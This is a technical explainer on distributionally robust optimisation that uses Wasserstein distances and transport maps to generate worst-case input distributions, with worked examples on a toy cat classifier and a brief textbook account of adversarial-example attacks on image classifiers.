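# Generating worst-case input distributions with transport maps, and what they reveal about classifiers

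## What is a worst-case distribution of inputs, and why draw samples from it?

A worst-case distribution of inputs for a predictive model is the one with the highest average loss among all distributions within a stated distance of an ordinary one. Researchers in statistics, operations research and machine learning study such distributions as part of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which looks for decisions that still perform acceptably when future data differ somewhat from past data. Most of this work computes how high the average loss can get. Some newer work generates the bad inputs themselves by constructing a transport map, a function that takes an ordinary input and returns one that the model handles poorly.

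### Risk under one distribution and under another

To judge a classifier, people usually run it on test data that played no part in its training and average a penalty over the results. The penalty is the loss, ℓ(θ, v), where θ stands for the model's parameters and v for an input. For classifiers the loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, so a confident right answer costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a lot. The average loss under a distribution Q is the risk under Q:

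R_Q(θ) = E_{v∼Q}[ℓ(θ, v)]

Test data come from one distribution, the reference distribution P. A low average loss on them indicates that R_P(θ) is low, but R_Q(θ) can be much higher for a distribution Q that looks nearly the same as P.

For example, suppose each photograph is represented by a single number x, and a classifier gives the label "cat" the probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Three test photographs, all of cats, have x = 1, 2 and 3. In worse light, photographs of the same three cats have x = −1, 1 and 3.

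| Reference input | Loss | Shifted input | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.313 | −1 | 1.313 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 1 | 0.313 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 3 | 0.049 |
| **Average** | **0.163** | | **0.558** |

The classifier has not changed at all, yet its risk has more than tripled and it now gets one cat in three wrong.

The same thing happens outside machine learning. *Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift*, an April 2026 tutorial for operations researchers by Cheng, Zhu and Xie, uses the example of a newsvendor who must order stock before knowing the demand. If each unsold copy costs h and each missed sale costs b, the best order is the b/(b + h) quantile of demand. With h = 1 and b = 3, that means ordering enough to cover demand on 75% of days. The quantile has to come from the demand the vendor will face, so a vendor who uses last year's figures after demand has risen will order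 too little, even if the calculation is correct.

### How far apart are two distributions?

The shifted cats seem close to the original ones, but we need to define "close". We can get a shifted distribution from P by applying a map to every input. For example, the map T(x) = 2x − 3 sends 1, 2 and 3 to −1, 1 and 3. If x comes from P, the distribution of T(x) is called the pushforward of P under T, written T#P. The probability of a region under T#P is the probability that T sends an input drawn from P into that region.

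A coupling, which is more general than a map, is a joint distribution of pairs (x, y) in which x follows P and y follows Q. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024), a survey of the field, compares the two distributions to piles of sand and a coupling to a plan for reshaping one pile into the other. The plan can split the sand at one spot among several destinations, which a map cannot do.

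Each coupling has a cost, the average squared distance between the two members of a pair. The Wasserstein-2 distance, W2, is the square root of the lowest cost that any coupling achieves:

W2(P, Q) = ( min over couplings π of E_{(x,y)∼π} ‖x − y‖² )^(1/2)

For equal numbers of equally weighted points on a line, *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) gives a shortcut, which is to sort both sets and pair them in order. For the cats this pairs 1 with −1, 2 with 1, and 3 with 3. The squared moves are 4, 1 and 0, their mean is 5/3, and W2 is √(5/3), or about 1.29. Another plan leaves the points at 1 and 3 where they are, since both sets contain them, and moves only the point at 2 to −1. Both plans move points three units in total, but the second is worse because it covers that distance in a single move, giving squared moves of 0, 9 and 0 and a mean of 3.

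Sorting does not work for images, which have thousands of coordinates. Kuhn and colleagues note that computing W2 is #P-hard even between a continuous distribution and one with only two points, which in practice rules out an efficient exact method for the general case.

### The DRO problem

With a distance in hand, the Wasserstein version of DRO takes one line:

min over θ, max over Q with W2(Q, P) ≤ δ, of E_{v∼Q}[ℓ(θ, v)]

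It is a game between two players. The modeller controls θ. The opponent controls Q and may pick any distribution whose W2 distance from P is at most the radius δ. The opponent moves second, with θ already on the table, so the modeller has to choose parameters whose worst case is tolerable. Nobody need be malicious here: Kuhn and colleagues call the inner maximisation "nature's subproblem". The Q that attains the maximum for a given θ is the worst-case distribution, which many papers call the least favourable distribution. (Many algorithms swap the hard limit δ for a charge on movement.)

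With the cat classifier fixed and δ set to the earlier value of 1.29, the worst-case distribution puts the three cats at about −1.17, 1.47 and 2.84, with a risk of 0.567. The bad light gave a risk of 0.558, close to the highest that any shift of that size could produce. About 94% of the squared movement goes to the cat that started nearest the decision boundary, because extra movement raises the loss fastest there.

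DRO sits between two older approaches. Stochastic programming minimises the average loss under a distribution assumed to be known. Robust optimisation guards against the worst single outcome in a set without using probabilities, which often makes it too cautious to be useful. Economists and operations researchers usually trace DRO to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 worked out how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known.

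Measuring closeness with W2 allows the worst-case distribution to include inputs absent from the data. A Wasserstein set lets probability move to new places, with a penalty that depends on distance, while a set that only reweights the data leaves every input where it was. Reweighting the three cats could at most put all the weight on x = 1, for a risk of 0.313, and could never produce the cat at −1.

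Ignoring distance causes a second problem, which Gao and Kleywegt (2016) illustrate with photographs in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*. They took the histogram of grey levels in a low-contrast copy of an image and measured how far it was from the histograms of the true image and of a version too dark to make out. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure, was 5.05 for the true image and 2.33 for the dark one, so any set defined by a limit on this divergence that included the true image would also include the dark one. The divergence compares the two histograms one grey level at a time and doesn't account for grey level 100 being nearly the same as grey level 101. The Wasserstein-1 distance, which uses plain distances where W2 uses squared ones, was 30.7 for the true image and 84.0 for the dark one, correctly placing the true image closer.

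### Adversarial examples

Many readers will know another form of harmful input, the adversarial example. This is an existing input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a model gets it wrong.

The fast gradient attack, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and uses only the signs of its coordinates, moving each input coordinate by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the loss: x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓℓ(θ, x)). In the best-known case, which *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces, one such step, too small to see, made the image classifier GoogLeNet label a photograph of a panda as a "gibbon".

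The projected gradient descent attack (PGD) takes many smaller steps. If a step moves the input past the limit ε, PGD moves it back to the nearest permitted point. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes a similar iterated attack by Kurakin and colleagues that gave better results than the single step. Both the single-step attack and PGD change one input at a time and limit each change separately, whereas δ limits an average over the whole distribution.

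### Why the worst-case value is not enough

Suppose an engineer solves the inner problem for the cat classifier and learns that its risk could rise from 0.16 to 0.57. That is useful to know, but the engineer can't tell from it what to fix, or that nearly all the increase comes from one cat near the boundary. The engineer can see where the increase comes from by looking at the worst-case distribution. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) states more generally that a meaningful stress test requires a good understanding of the distributions that attain the worst case, and shows how to construct them, for certain losses, by solving a convex program.

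The tutorial by Cheng and colleagues argues that decision-makers need scenarios that are "adverse but plausible". Historical records contain the fewest examples of the events that matter most for reliability, such as strange road conditions, extreme power grid failures or atypical patients, so sampling from the records rarely produces them. Asking for the worst conceivable input is no better, because the answer is likely to be something that would never happen. Planners also need the scenarios themselves, to examine and to use in later analysis.

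Samples from the worst-case distribution let people check whether its inputs are plausible. A small W2 distance is a proxy for plausibility, and how good a proxy it is depends on the coordinates used to measure distance. Two images can be close pixel by pixel even if one is a picture that no camera would take. No one can detect this from the worst-case value alone, but someone who knows the field can look through a few dozen samples and identify the ones that deserve concern. The same samples can then serve as a fixed test for the next version of the model, though inputs chosen to hurt one model need not be the worst ones for another.

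Worst-case samples can also be used for training. In the tutorial's worked example, Cheng and colleagues chose a portfolio of six exchange-traded funds using daily returns up to the end of 2024. They first trained a generative model to imitate ordinary returns and drew samples from it. They then shifted each sample to increase the portfolio's shortfall, while adjusting the portfolio against the shifted samples. A parameter γ controlled how freely the samples could move. They tried four values of γ from 0.01 to 10 and compared the resulting portfolios with one fitted to the unshifted samples. They tested the portfolios on later returns, both unchanged and with 0.001 subtracted from every daily return. The portfolio with γ = 0.1 did best.

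The tutorial presents this as a demonstration. It covers six assets and one test period, and 0.1 was identified as the best value from that same period, so an investor at the end of 2024 could not have chosen it this way. The tutorial also notes that many problems do not need these methods. When data are scarce, or when the decision depends on little more than a mean or a quantile, resampling the historical records may do just as well and is easier to explain.

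Classical DRO provides worst-case distributions, but their form limits their use as a source of new samples. Gao and Kleywegt proved that when the reference distribution is a set of N data points and a worst-case distribution exists, there is one with at most N + 1 points. It moves each data point to a single new position, except that it may split one of them between two. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2025) object in *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space* that such a distribution takes a lot of computation to find for large N and consists only of altered training points. For 10,000 training images, it is a list of at most 10,001 altered images, with no rule for altering a new image.

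## How does a search over distributions become a search for a map?

A rule that can alter any image is more useful to an engineer than a list of altered training images, and such a rule is a map. In *Flow-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023) showed how to search for the map directly instead of the worst-case distribution. Their method, FlowDRO, represents the map with a neural network, but the mathematical result behind it holds for maps of any kind. The model's parameters θ stay fixed in the argument, so the loss depends only on the input v, and we can write ℓ(v) for ℓ(θ, v).

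### Charging for movement

The constrained problem looks for the highest risk among distributions with W2(P, Q) ≤ δ. This limit ties all the inputs together, because any squared distance that the opponent spends on one photograph is no longer available for the others. A standard move in optimisation is to replace the limit by a charge:

max over Q of E_{v∼Q}[ℓ(v)] − W2(P, Q)²/(2γ)

In this penalised problem the opponent may choose any distribution with a finite average squared length, but pays 1/(2γ) for each unit of squared distance. (Many papers write λ for this price. Xu and colleagues also minimise the negative loss V = −ℓ instead of maximising ℓ.)

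Any solution Q* of the penalised problem also solves a constrained problem. If r is the distance from P to Q*, then Q* is the worst-case distribution within radius r of P. Suppose another distribution within that radius had a higher risk. Its penalty would be no larger than that of Q*, so it would achieve a higher value in the penalised problem, which contradicts Q* being a solution. A larger γ reduces the penalty for moving away from P and so allows a larger r.

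### Brenier's theorem

The penalised problem still contains W2, which is itself a minimum over couplings. A map gives a particularly simple coupling, in which every input has exactly one destination. If T pushes P onto Q, then the pairs (x, T(x)) are a coupling of P and Q, and their average squared distance can't be below the minimum:

W2(P, Q)² ≤ E_{x∼P} ‖T(x) − x‖²

Monge's problem is to find the map from P to Q with the smallest right-hand side. In 1991 Yann Brenier proved that if P has a density, and both distributions have finite average squared length, then exactly one map achieves equality, apart from changes on a set of probability zero. No plan for moving P onto Q does better than this optimal transport map, even if the plan can split the probability at a point among several destinations.

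A distribution has a density when no set of zero volume carries any of its probability. If P has no density, there may be no map that pushes it onto Q. For example, suppose P puts all its probability at 0, and Q puts half at −1 and half at 1. A coupling can send half the probability to each point, but a map must send 0 to a single point, so no map pushes P onto Q.

An optimal map may not exist even when no single point carries any probability. Suppose P is spread evenly along a vertical segment in the plane, and Q is split equally between two copies of that segment, one unit to the left and one unit to the right. The optimal coupling splits the probability at every height and sends half straight left and half straight right, for an average squared distance of 1. A map sends each point to only one side, so it must also move some points up or down to cover both copies evenly. Cutting the segment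 into ever shorter pieces and sending them alternately left and right brings the average squared distance arbitrarily close to 1, but no map reaches 1.

Assuming that images have a density is an idealisation, because stored pixels usually take one of 256 brightness levels and realistic pictures probably fill only a thin part of the space of all pixel values. Adding a little random noise to each image would give their distribution a density.

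### The equivalence

Give each distribution Q its penalised score, and give each map T a score of its own:

J(Q) = E_{v∼Q}[ℓ(v)] − W2(P, Q)²/(2γ)

K(T) = E_{x∼P}[ ℓ(T(x)) − ‖T(x) − x‖²/(2γ) ]

Xu and colleagues proved that maximising J and maximising K are the same problem when P has a density. Their proof uses two facts.

The first is that K(T) ≤ J(T#P) for every map T. Both scores contain the same risk, because applying T to a draw from P gives a draw from T#P. But K subtracts a penalty for how far T moves the inputs, while J subtracts a penalty only for the least movement needed to turn P into T#P.

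The second fact comes from Brenier's theorem. Every Q has an optimal transport map T_Q, which turns the original distribution into Q while moving inputs the smallest possible average squared distance, so K(T_Q) = J(Q).

Now suppose that T* maximises K. For any distribution Q,

J(Q) = K(T_Q) ≤ K(T*) ≤ J(T*#P)

so no distribution scores higher than T*#P. Pushing P through the best map gives a solution of the penalised problem. Taking Q = T*#P in the same chain turns both inequalities into equalities, which means that T* wastes no movement. It must be the optimal transport map from P to T*#P, even though nobody required this of it.

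For the other direction, suppose that Q* maximises J. For any map T,

K(T) ≤ J(T#P) ≤ J(Q*) = K(T_{Q*})

so the optimal transport map from P to Q* maximises K, and the two maximum values are equal.

K is much easier to compute because it doesn't contain W2. It is an average, over ordinary inputs, of a quantity calculated from x and T(x), so a small batch of images is enough to estimate it. The target distribution doesn't have to be specified in advance, and T doesn't have to be invertible or efficient.

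The proof does not require risk to be an average, and Xu and colleagues state the result for any finite-valued function of the distribution in place of E_{v∼Q}[ℓ(v)]. For an average loss, though, there is a shortcut.

### One input at a time

K(T) is the average over x of a quantity that depends only on x and T(x). Nothing links the destination of one input to the destination of another, so the opponent can choose each separately:

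T*(x) = the v that maximises ℓ(v) − ‖v − x‖²/(2γ)

Once movement carries a fixed penalty, the search over functions becomes a separate search for each input's destination, so the opponent can decide where to move each photograph without considering the rest. The constrained problem can't be split this way, because its inputs share a limit on total movement.

The separation also shows that Brenier's theorem isn't needed to prove that some map produces a worst-case distribution, as long as every input has a best destination. For any Q and any coupling of P with Q, the value of ℓ(y) − ‖x − y‖²/(2γ) at each pair (x, y) is at most its maximum over all destinations from x. Averaging over the pairs shows that J(Q) is at most K(T*), so sending each input to its best destination gives a worst-case distribution whether or not P has a density. Xu and colleagues give this argument for a finite dataset.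 The density is still needed to guarantee that a map can produce every worst-case distribution. If two destinations tie for best for an input that carries positive probability, a distribution that splits that input between them is also optimal, and no map produces it.

The maximum value at each x has a name in optimisation. The Moreau envelope of a function f is

u(x, γ) = min over v of [ f(v) + ‖v − x‖²/(2γ) ]

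and the v that attains the minimum is the proximal point of x. With f = −ℓ, the proximal point is T*(x), and the best penalised score is −E_{x∼P}[u(x, γ)].

Putting the radius back gives the dual form of the constrained problem:

max over Q with W2(P, Q) ≤ δ of E_{v∼Q}[ℓ(v)] = min over γ of { δ²/(2γ) − E_{x∼P}[u(x, γ)] }

(γ may be infinite, which removes the penalty on movement.) The left side can't exceed the right because, for any Q within the radius, the risk is the penalised score plus a penalty of at most δ²/(2γ), and the penalised score is at most −E[u]. Equality is harder to prove. Gao and Kleywegt established it for any reference distribution, with or without a density, as long as the loss has no downward jumps at single points and doesn't grow too fast. Blanchet and Murthy proved a similarly general result, as Xu and colleagues note. The growth condition matters because the penalised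 score can otherwise have no upper limit. This happens, for example, if the loss is v² and γ is above 1/2, since the loss then grows faster than the penalty as the opponent moves points farther.

We can check this on the three cats, with x = 1, 2 and 3 and loss log(1 + e^(−x)). For a radius of δ = 1.29, the right side is 0.630 at γ = 2 and 0.642 at γ = 4. It is lowest at γ ≈ 2.84, where it equals 0.567, the worst-case risk for that radius.

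Xu and colleagues object that the dual form yields the worst-case risk but does not identify the worst-case distribution. This is a little too strong, because the maximising v for each x is a worst-case sample whenever it is unique. Their better objection is the practical one that finding v usually means running an iterative search for each input, and for a deep network's loss the search may stop at a local peak.

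### An implicit step uphill

If the loss is differentiable, its derivative and that of the charge must balance at the best destination. The gradient of ℓ(v) − ‖v − x‖²/(2γ) with respect to v is ∇ℓ(v) − (v − x)/γ. Setting it to zero at v = T(x) gives the first-order condition

T(x) = x + γ∇ℓ(T(x))

This looks like gradient ascent, which raises the loss by moving from x to x + γ∇ℓ(x). Ordinary gradient ascent is explicit because it uses the gradient at the starting point. Here the gradient is taken at the destination, so the destination appears on both sides of the equation and has to be solved for. Numerical analysts call this an implicit or backward Euler step. Both kinds of step approximate the path of a point that climbs the loss continuously, dx/dt = ∇ℓ(x), over a time γ.

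With γ = 2, the cat at x = 1 moves to 0, which is on the decision boundary. The slope of the loss at v is −1/(1 + e^v), which is −1/2 at v = 0, and 1 + 2 × (−1/2) = 0. An explicit step would use the slope at the starting point, −0.27, and stop at 0.46.

| Reference input | After an explicit step | Loss | After the implicit step | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.489 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 1.76 | 0.159 | 1.69 | 0.170 |
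| 3 | 2.91 | 0.053 | 2.90 | 0.054 |

With γ at about 2.84, the same equation gives the worst-case distribution for δ = 1.29.

An explicit step can overshoot a peak and land somewhere with a lower loss than before. The best destination never does. Staying at x is always an option and costs nothing, so the score at T(x) must be at least ℓ(x). Rearranging,

ℓ(T(x)) ≥ ℓ(x) + ‖T(x) − x‖²/(2γ)

The map pushes samples towards high risk in the sense that every input it moves ends up with a higher loss, and the increase is at least as large as the transport penalty for the move.

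The guarantee applies only to the true maximiser, and the first-order condition alone doesn't identify it, because the condition also holds at local peaks and even at low points of the score. When γ is smaller than 1/L, where L is the fastest rate at which the gradient of the loss can change, the score has only one peak and no other point satisfies the condition. For the cats L is 1/4, so any γ below 4 is small enough.

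Xu and colleagues derived the same condition by starting from the worst-case distribution. They shifted a candidate distribution slightly in every possible direction and worked out when no shift would improve its penalised score. Their argument requires the worst-case distribution to have a density, but it doesn't require the loss to be concave or convex. It shows that a worst-case sample y came from the ordinary input y − γ∇ℓ(y). This time there is no equation to solve, because the gradient can be computed directly from y. The cat at 0 came from 0 − 2 × (−1/2) = 1.

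### A finite dataset under a fixed budget

In practice P is available only through N data points, and the classical approach treats those points, each with probability 1/N, as the whole reference distribution. The opponent can then scatter the probability of each point wherever it likes. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* writes the problem in exactly this way, with one unknown distribution of destinations for each data point and a single budget for the total movement. (It charges for plain distance, as in W1.)

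If the objective penalizes movement, the opponent gains nothing by splitting a point's mass among several destinations and can move all of it to the best one. If a fixed budget limits movement instead, the opponent may have to split a point's mass.

This is easy to see if we replace the cross-entropy with a loss that is 1 for every cat with x ≤ 0 and 0 for every other cat. With δ = 1, the opponent can move the three cats by a total squared distance of 3. Moving the cat at 1 to the boundary at 0 uses 1 unit. Moving the cat at 2 there would use 4, but only 2 remain, so the opponent moves half of that cat's probability to 0 and leaves the other half at 2. The error rate is then one half. No map could get the error rate above one third, because a map has to move the second cat entirely or not at all.

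This greedy strategy, in which the opponent starts with the points closest to the boundary and splits the last one, comes from an example by Gao and Kleywegt. In the penalised version, the cat at 2 stays if γ is below 2 and moves if γ is above 2. At γ = 2, the gain of 1 equals the penalty of 4/(2γ), so staying and moving are both optimal. Staying leaves some of the budget unused and moving exceeds it, so the constrained solution is an even mixture of the two. Gao and Kleywegt proved that whenever a worst-case distribution exists, there is one that mixes at most two pushforwards of P, and both maps send each input to a destination that is optimal in the penalised version for the same γ.

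When the data distribution has a density, the opponent doesn't need to split the mass at any single point. Brenier's theorem also applies to the worst-case distribution of the constrained problem, so some map reaches that distribution within the budget. For example, if cats were spread continuously around 2, the opponent could move some of them and leave the others, without splitting the mass of any one cat.

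A worst-case distribution may not exist. Gao and Kleywegt give an example that uses W1, where P puts all its probability at 0 and the loss is zero up to some threshold, then rises with slope 1. The opponent keeps raising the risk by moving a smaller share of the probability farther away, so the risk approaches the radius but never reaches it.

### How large is the classical problem?

The convex program in the *Data-driven* paper applies when the loss is the maximum of K concave functions, and it gives each data point up to K destinations with adjustable weights. Many losses in operations research have this form, but a deep classifier's loss generally does not have it with a manageable K.

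Xu and colleagues raise a different concern about size, which is that the discrete formulation leads to a linear program with O(n²) variables for n training points. They write that the work of solving a linear program typically grows with the square of the number of variables. Doubling the dataset would then multiply the work by about 16.

In *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Wasserstein Uncertainty Sets*, Xie, Gao and Xie (2021) used this approach to decide which of two distributions an observation came from when data are scarce. The opponent shifts both distributions to make them overlap as much as possible. They proved that there is always a worst-case pair that puts probability only on the existing data points. The program therefore needs one variable for each way of moving probability from one data point to another, for each distribution. With 5,000 images of each of two handwritten digits,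 there are 10,000 data points and about 200 million variables.

This count is right for that problem, but it is a poor argument against finite datasets in general. Restricting the destinations to existing data points works there because the opponent's only aim is overlap. An opponent trying to raise a classifier's loss would usually prefer new positions. Xu and colleagues themselves show that the penalised problem for a classifier splits into n separate searches, each over one input's destination, so the work grows in proportion to n. The penalised problem is hard because the shape of the loss can give each search many local peaks.

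### What happens to a new input?

The solution for a finite dataset doesn't determine where the map should send a new photograph. The photograph has probability zero under the empirical distribution, so the average over the dataset is the same wherever the map sends it.

Xu and colleagues raise the same problem in hypothesis testing, where they describe the detector as defined only on the training points. In their example, which uses samples from two overlapping normal distributions, the discrete method shifts probability among the training samples, while FlowDRO learns a continuous map that also moves test samples. Xie and colleagues partly answer this criticism by proving that their optimal test extends from the data points to the whole space. But the extended test only classifies new observations and doesn't turn them into worst-case ones.

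For the penalised problem, a new input x can be handled by keeping γ and searching for the best destination from x. Cheng and colleagues count this fresh search as a drawback of pointwise methods. A trained network avoids it by producing a destination in one forward pass. So for a differentiable classifier with known parameters, a learned map mainly adds speed, and perhaps smoothness, to what pointwise search can already do.

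The equivalence theorem assumes that P has a density, but training uses an average over a finite sample, which has none, so the theorem doesn't guarantee good outputs for new inputs. A network flexible enough to send each training image anywhere could achieve the best possible training score and still behave arbitrarily between those images. Anything it gets right elsewhere comes from its tendency to send similar inputs to similar places. Xu and colleagues rely on this tendency when they write that neural networks "implicitly regularize" the solution. This is a reasonable expectation about networks, but Brenier's theorem doesn't imply it. Cheng and colleagues say that their theory does not address the effect of finite samples.

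The best map can also be discontinuous. With the error-counting loss and γ = 2, it sends every cat between 0 and 2 to the boundary and leaves every cat above 2 in place, so it jumps at 2. A continuous network can't reproduce this jump, so it will move some cats near 2 only part of the way to the boundary, which adds to the movement penalty without turning those cats into errors.

We can evaluate a learned map T by applying it to held-out inputs and recording the average loss on the moved inputs and the average squared distance T moves them. Since W2(P, T#P)² is at most the average squared distance, these measurements give an estimate of the risk of T#P and, up to sampling error, an upper bound on its distance from P. This holds even if T is far from optimal.

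The dual form gives an upper bound on the risk at a given radius, which a map alone can't provide. But computing that bound requires finding the highest score over all destinations from each input, and for a deep image classifier there is usually no practical way to be sure of having found it.

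## What does the regularisation parameter control?

Learned maps and pointwise searches both need a value for γ. Each unit of squared distance that an input moves incurs a penalty of 1/(2γ), measured in units of loss, so γ sets the trade-off between loss gained and distance moved.

### From γ to a radius

Nobody chooses the radius in the penalised problem. It comes out of the solution Q, as δ(γ) = W2(P, Q). The first-order condition T(x) = x + γ∇ℓ(T(x)) gives a formula for it, because each input moves a distance of γ‖∇ℓ(T(x))‖ and the best map wastes no movement:

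δ(γ) = γ · (E_{v∼Q} ‖∇ℓ(v)‖²)^(1/2)

The radius is γ times the root-mean-square slope of the loss at the inputs' destinations. For the three cats from the earlier sections, with loss log(1 + e^(−x)), the radius grows as follows.

| γ | Destinations of 1, 2 and 3 | Radius δ | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.85, 1.94, 2.98 | 0.09 | 0.180 |
| 1 | 0.66, 1.87, 2.95 | 0.21 | 0.204 |
| 2 | 0, 1.69, 2.90 | 0.61 | 0.306 |
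| 3 | −1.41, 1.41, 2.83 | 1.44 | 0.635 |
| 4 | −2.76, 0, 2.76 | 2.46 | 1.193 |
| 5 | −3.90, −2.68, 2.68 | 3.92 | 2.244 |

Doubling γ from 2 to 4 roughly quadruples the radius, because the cats move to places where the loss is steeper.

A larger γ never gives a smaller radius. Suppose γ₁ < γ₂, and let the two solutions have risks R₁ and R₂ and radii δ₁ and δ₂. Each solution scores at least as well as the other under its own γ:

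R₁ − δ₁²/(2γ₁) ≥ R₂ − δ₂²/(2γ₁)

R₂ − δ₂²/(2γ₂) ≥ R₁ − δ₁²/(2γ₂)

Adding the two lines cancels the risks and leaves (δ₂² − δ₁²)(1/(2γ₁) − 1/(2γ₂)) ≥ 0. The second factor is positive, so δ₂ is at least δ₁.

The exchange rate, 1/(2γ), is also the slope of the worst-case risk as a function of the squared radius. For the cats, raising γ from 2.84 to 3 increases the squared radius from 1.67 to 2.06 and the risk from 0.567 to 0.635. The risk therefore rises by 0.17 per unit of squared radius, in line with the values of 1/(2γ) at the two ends, 0.176 and 0.167.

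### Two losses with exact answers

The simplest case is a linear loss, ℓ(v) = a·v. Its slope is a everywhere, so

T(x) = x + γa and δ = γ‖a‖

Every input shifts by the same vector, so the distribution keeps its shape. The risk rises by γ‖a‖², and the penalty on movement offsets half of that increase. A portfolio with weights w has a loss of −w·r when its assets return r, so a = −w and the worst case lowers each asset's return in proportion to its weight. If the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the first return falls four times as much as the second.

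With a curved loss, the radius no longer grows in proportion to γ. Take ℓ(v) = ρv²/2 in one dimension, with ρ > 0. The first-order condition is v = x + γρv, which gives

T(x) = x/(1 − γρ)

This map stretches the distribution away from zero, and the stretch grows without limit as γ approaches 1/ρ. If the inputs have mean zero and standard deviation s, the radius is sγρ/(1 − γρ). With ρ = 1 and s = 1 this is γ/(1 − γ), so γ = 1/3 gives a radius of 0.5. Every input is then multiplied by 1.5, and the risk rises from 0.5 to 1.125.

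A radius of 1 corresponds to γ = 0.5, a radius of 9 to 0.9, and a radius of 99 to 0.99. The constrained problem therefore has a solution at every finite radius, and the matching γ is always below 1. At γ = 1 the curvature of the loss cancels the curvature of the charge, so the penalised score has no upper limit, as with the loss v² in the previous section, and the penalised problem has no solution.

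### The threshold at 1/ρ

The same threshold applies to other losses if ρ is an upper bound on the second derivative of the loss along any straight line. The charge contributes −1/γ to the second derivative of the score, so the total is at most ρ − 1/γ. When γ < 1/ρ, this bound is negative and each input has one best destination. The previous section used the condition γ < 1/L, where L bounds how fast the gradient changes in either direction. Only upward curvature matters, so 1/ρ can be larger than 1/L.

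A lemma by Cheng and colleagues implies that, below the threshold, the best map is also continuous and stretches the distance between two inputs by a factor of at most 1/(1 − γρ). For the quadratic loss, the best map stretches every distance by exactly this factor, so the bound can't be improved.

For the cats, the threshold is still γ = 4. If the classifier were steeper and assigned "cat" a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−wx)), ρ would be w²/4 and the threshold would be 4/w², so doubling w would divide the threshold by four.

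The last row of the table, with γ = 5, is above the threshold. If we apply the same γ to cats at every position, their destinations change abruptly at x = 2.5. A cat at 2.49 moves across the decision boundary to about −1.80, while a cat at 2.51 stays on the correct side, at about 1.80. No worst-case cat lies between −1.78 and 1.78, because the loss steepens so quickly there that stopping is never optimal.

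At exactly 2.5 the two destinations tie. Such ties don't matter if P has a density, because the inputs with more than one best destination then have probability zero. (Adding ‖x‖²/(2γ) to the best score at x gives a convex function of x. Convex functions are differentiable except on a set of zero volume, and wherever this one is differentiable there can be only one best destination.)

In a finite dataset, a tie between two destinations can make the radius jump. At γ = 6, moving the cat at 3 to 2.58 or to −2.58 gives the same objective value. The radius is 4.84 if it moves to 2.58 and 5.81 if it moves to −2.58, and no value of γ gives a map with a radius in between. If the cats were spread continuously, as in the earlier error-counting example, the radius would not jump.

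The radius depends on the slope of the loss as well as on γ, so a method restricted to small γ can sometimes handle large shifts, contrary to what Cheng and colleagues argue. With the quadratic loss, for example, values of γ below the threshold produce every radius. Their argument is stronger for a steep classifier. The slope of the loss for the cats is at most w, so below the threshold the radius stays under (4/w²) × w = 4/w, which is 4 units for w = 1 but only 0.4 for w = 10.

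### Does the worst-case distribution have a density?

For a smooth loss on an unbounded space, inputs don't pile up on a single high-loss point at any γ, even above this threshold. The threshold therefore doesn't determine whether Q has a density.

The reason lies in the inverse map from the previous section, which gives the starting point of an input that ends up at v:

S(v) = v − γ∇ℓ(v)

So two different inputs can't share a destination. If the gradient of the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, S stretches distances by at most a factor of 1 + γL. A map with such a limit (a Lipschitz map) sends sets of zero volume to sets of zero volume. If P has a density, Q therefore gives zero probability to any set A of zero volume, because the inputs that moved into A all lie in S(A), which also has zero volume. This holds whether or not γ is below 1/ρ, as long as the inputs have best destinations.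 For the cats at γ = 5, the worst-case distribution has a gap in the middle but no single point with positive probability.

Xu and colleagues assume that the worst-case distribution Q has a density, which they say is reasonable when P has one. They also assume a smooth loss. If the loss is smooth and P has a density, any global solution of the penalised problem has a density too, so they don't need the extra assumption for global solutions. Zhu, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Iterative Algorithms in Continuous Probability Spaces*, also work with continuous worst-case distributions. The assumption behind their basic convergence result limits how the loss varies with the model's parameters but not with the input, so it allows losses for which Q has no density.

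A sharp peak in the loss is enough to leave the worst-case distribution without a density. With ℓ(v) = −|v|, every input within γ of zero moves exactly to zero. If P is a standard normal distribution and γ = 1, about 68% of the probability ends up there. This loss never curves upward, so there is no threshold for γ to exceed, and the collapse happens at every positive γ. The error-counting loss from the previous section similarly moves a whole range of cats to the decision boundary.

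The losses of many image classifiers have kinks because their layers use the ReLU function, max(0, z). Inputs can collect on a kink that points upward, like a ridge. If the kink points downward, like a valley, the curvature there is infinite, so no positive γ is below the threshold. Cheng and colleagues used SiLU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, in their image classifiers, so the density argument applies to their losses.

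Limits on the inputs can also make probability pile up at those limits. Suppose the loss is v²/2 but inputs must stay between −1 and 1, as pixel values must stay between black and white. With γ = 0.5, the map doubles each input and replaces any result outside the limits with the nearest limit, so half of a uniform distribution ends up exactly at −1 or 1. Once γ reaches 1, the whole distribution does. This problem mainly affects pixels, because latent coordinates, the compressed descriptions that an autoencoder assigns to images, usually have no hard limits.

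Even when Q has a density, its samples can be nearly identical. Near a smooth peak of the loss where the second derivative is −c, the best map shrinks distances by a factor of 1 + γc. With c = 10 and γ = 8, inputs end up 81 times closer together. Cheng and colleagues write that the penalty on movement anchors each output to its input and keeps the map from collapsing to a single worst-case point. This is true for a smooth loss, but the penalty weakens as γ grows, and a person looking at the samples might not be able to tell 81-fold shrinkage from a collapse.

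### Choosing γ in practice

The penalty ‖T(x) − x‖²/(2γ) has to be in the same units as the loss, so γ has units of squared distance per unit of loss. Changing the pixel scale from 0–1 to 0–255 multiplies every distance by 255, so γ has to be 65,025 times as large to describe the same problem. Doubling an image's width and height gives it four times as many pixels, so the same visible change has about four times the squared distance. If we double the loss, we have to halve γ to keep the problem the same.

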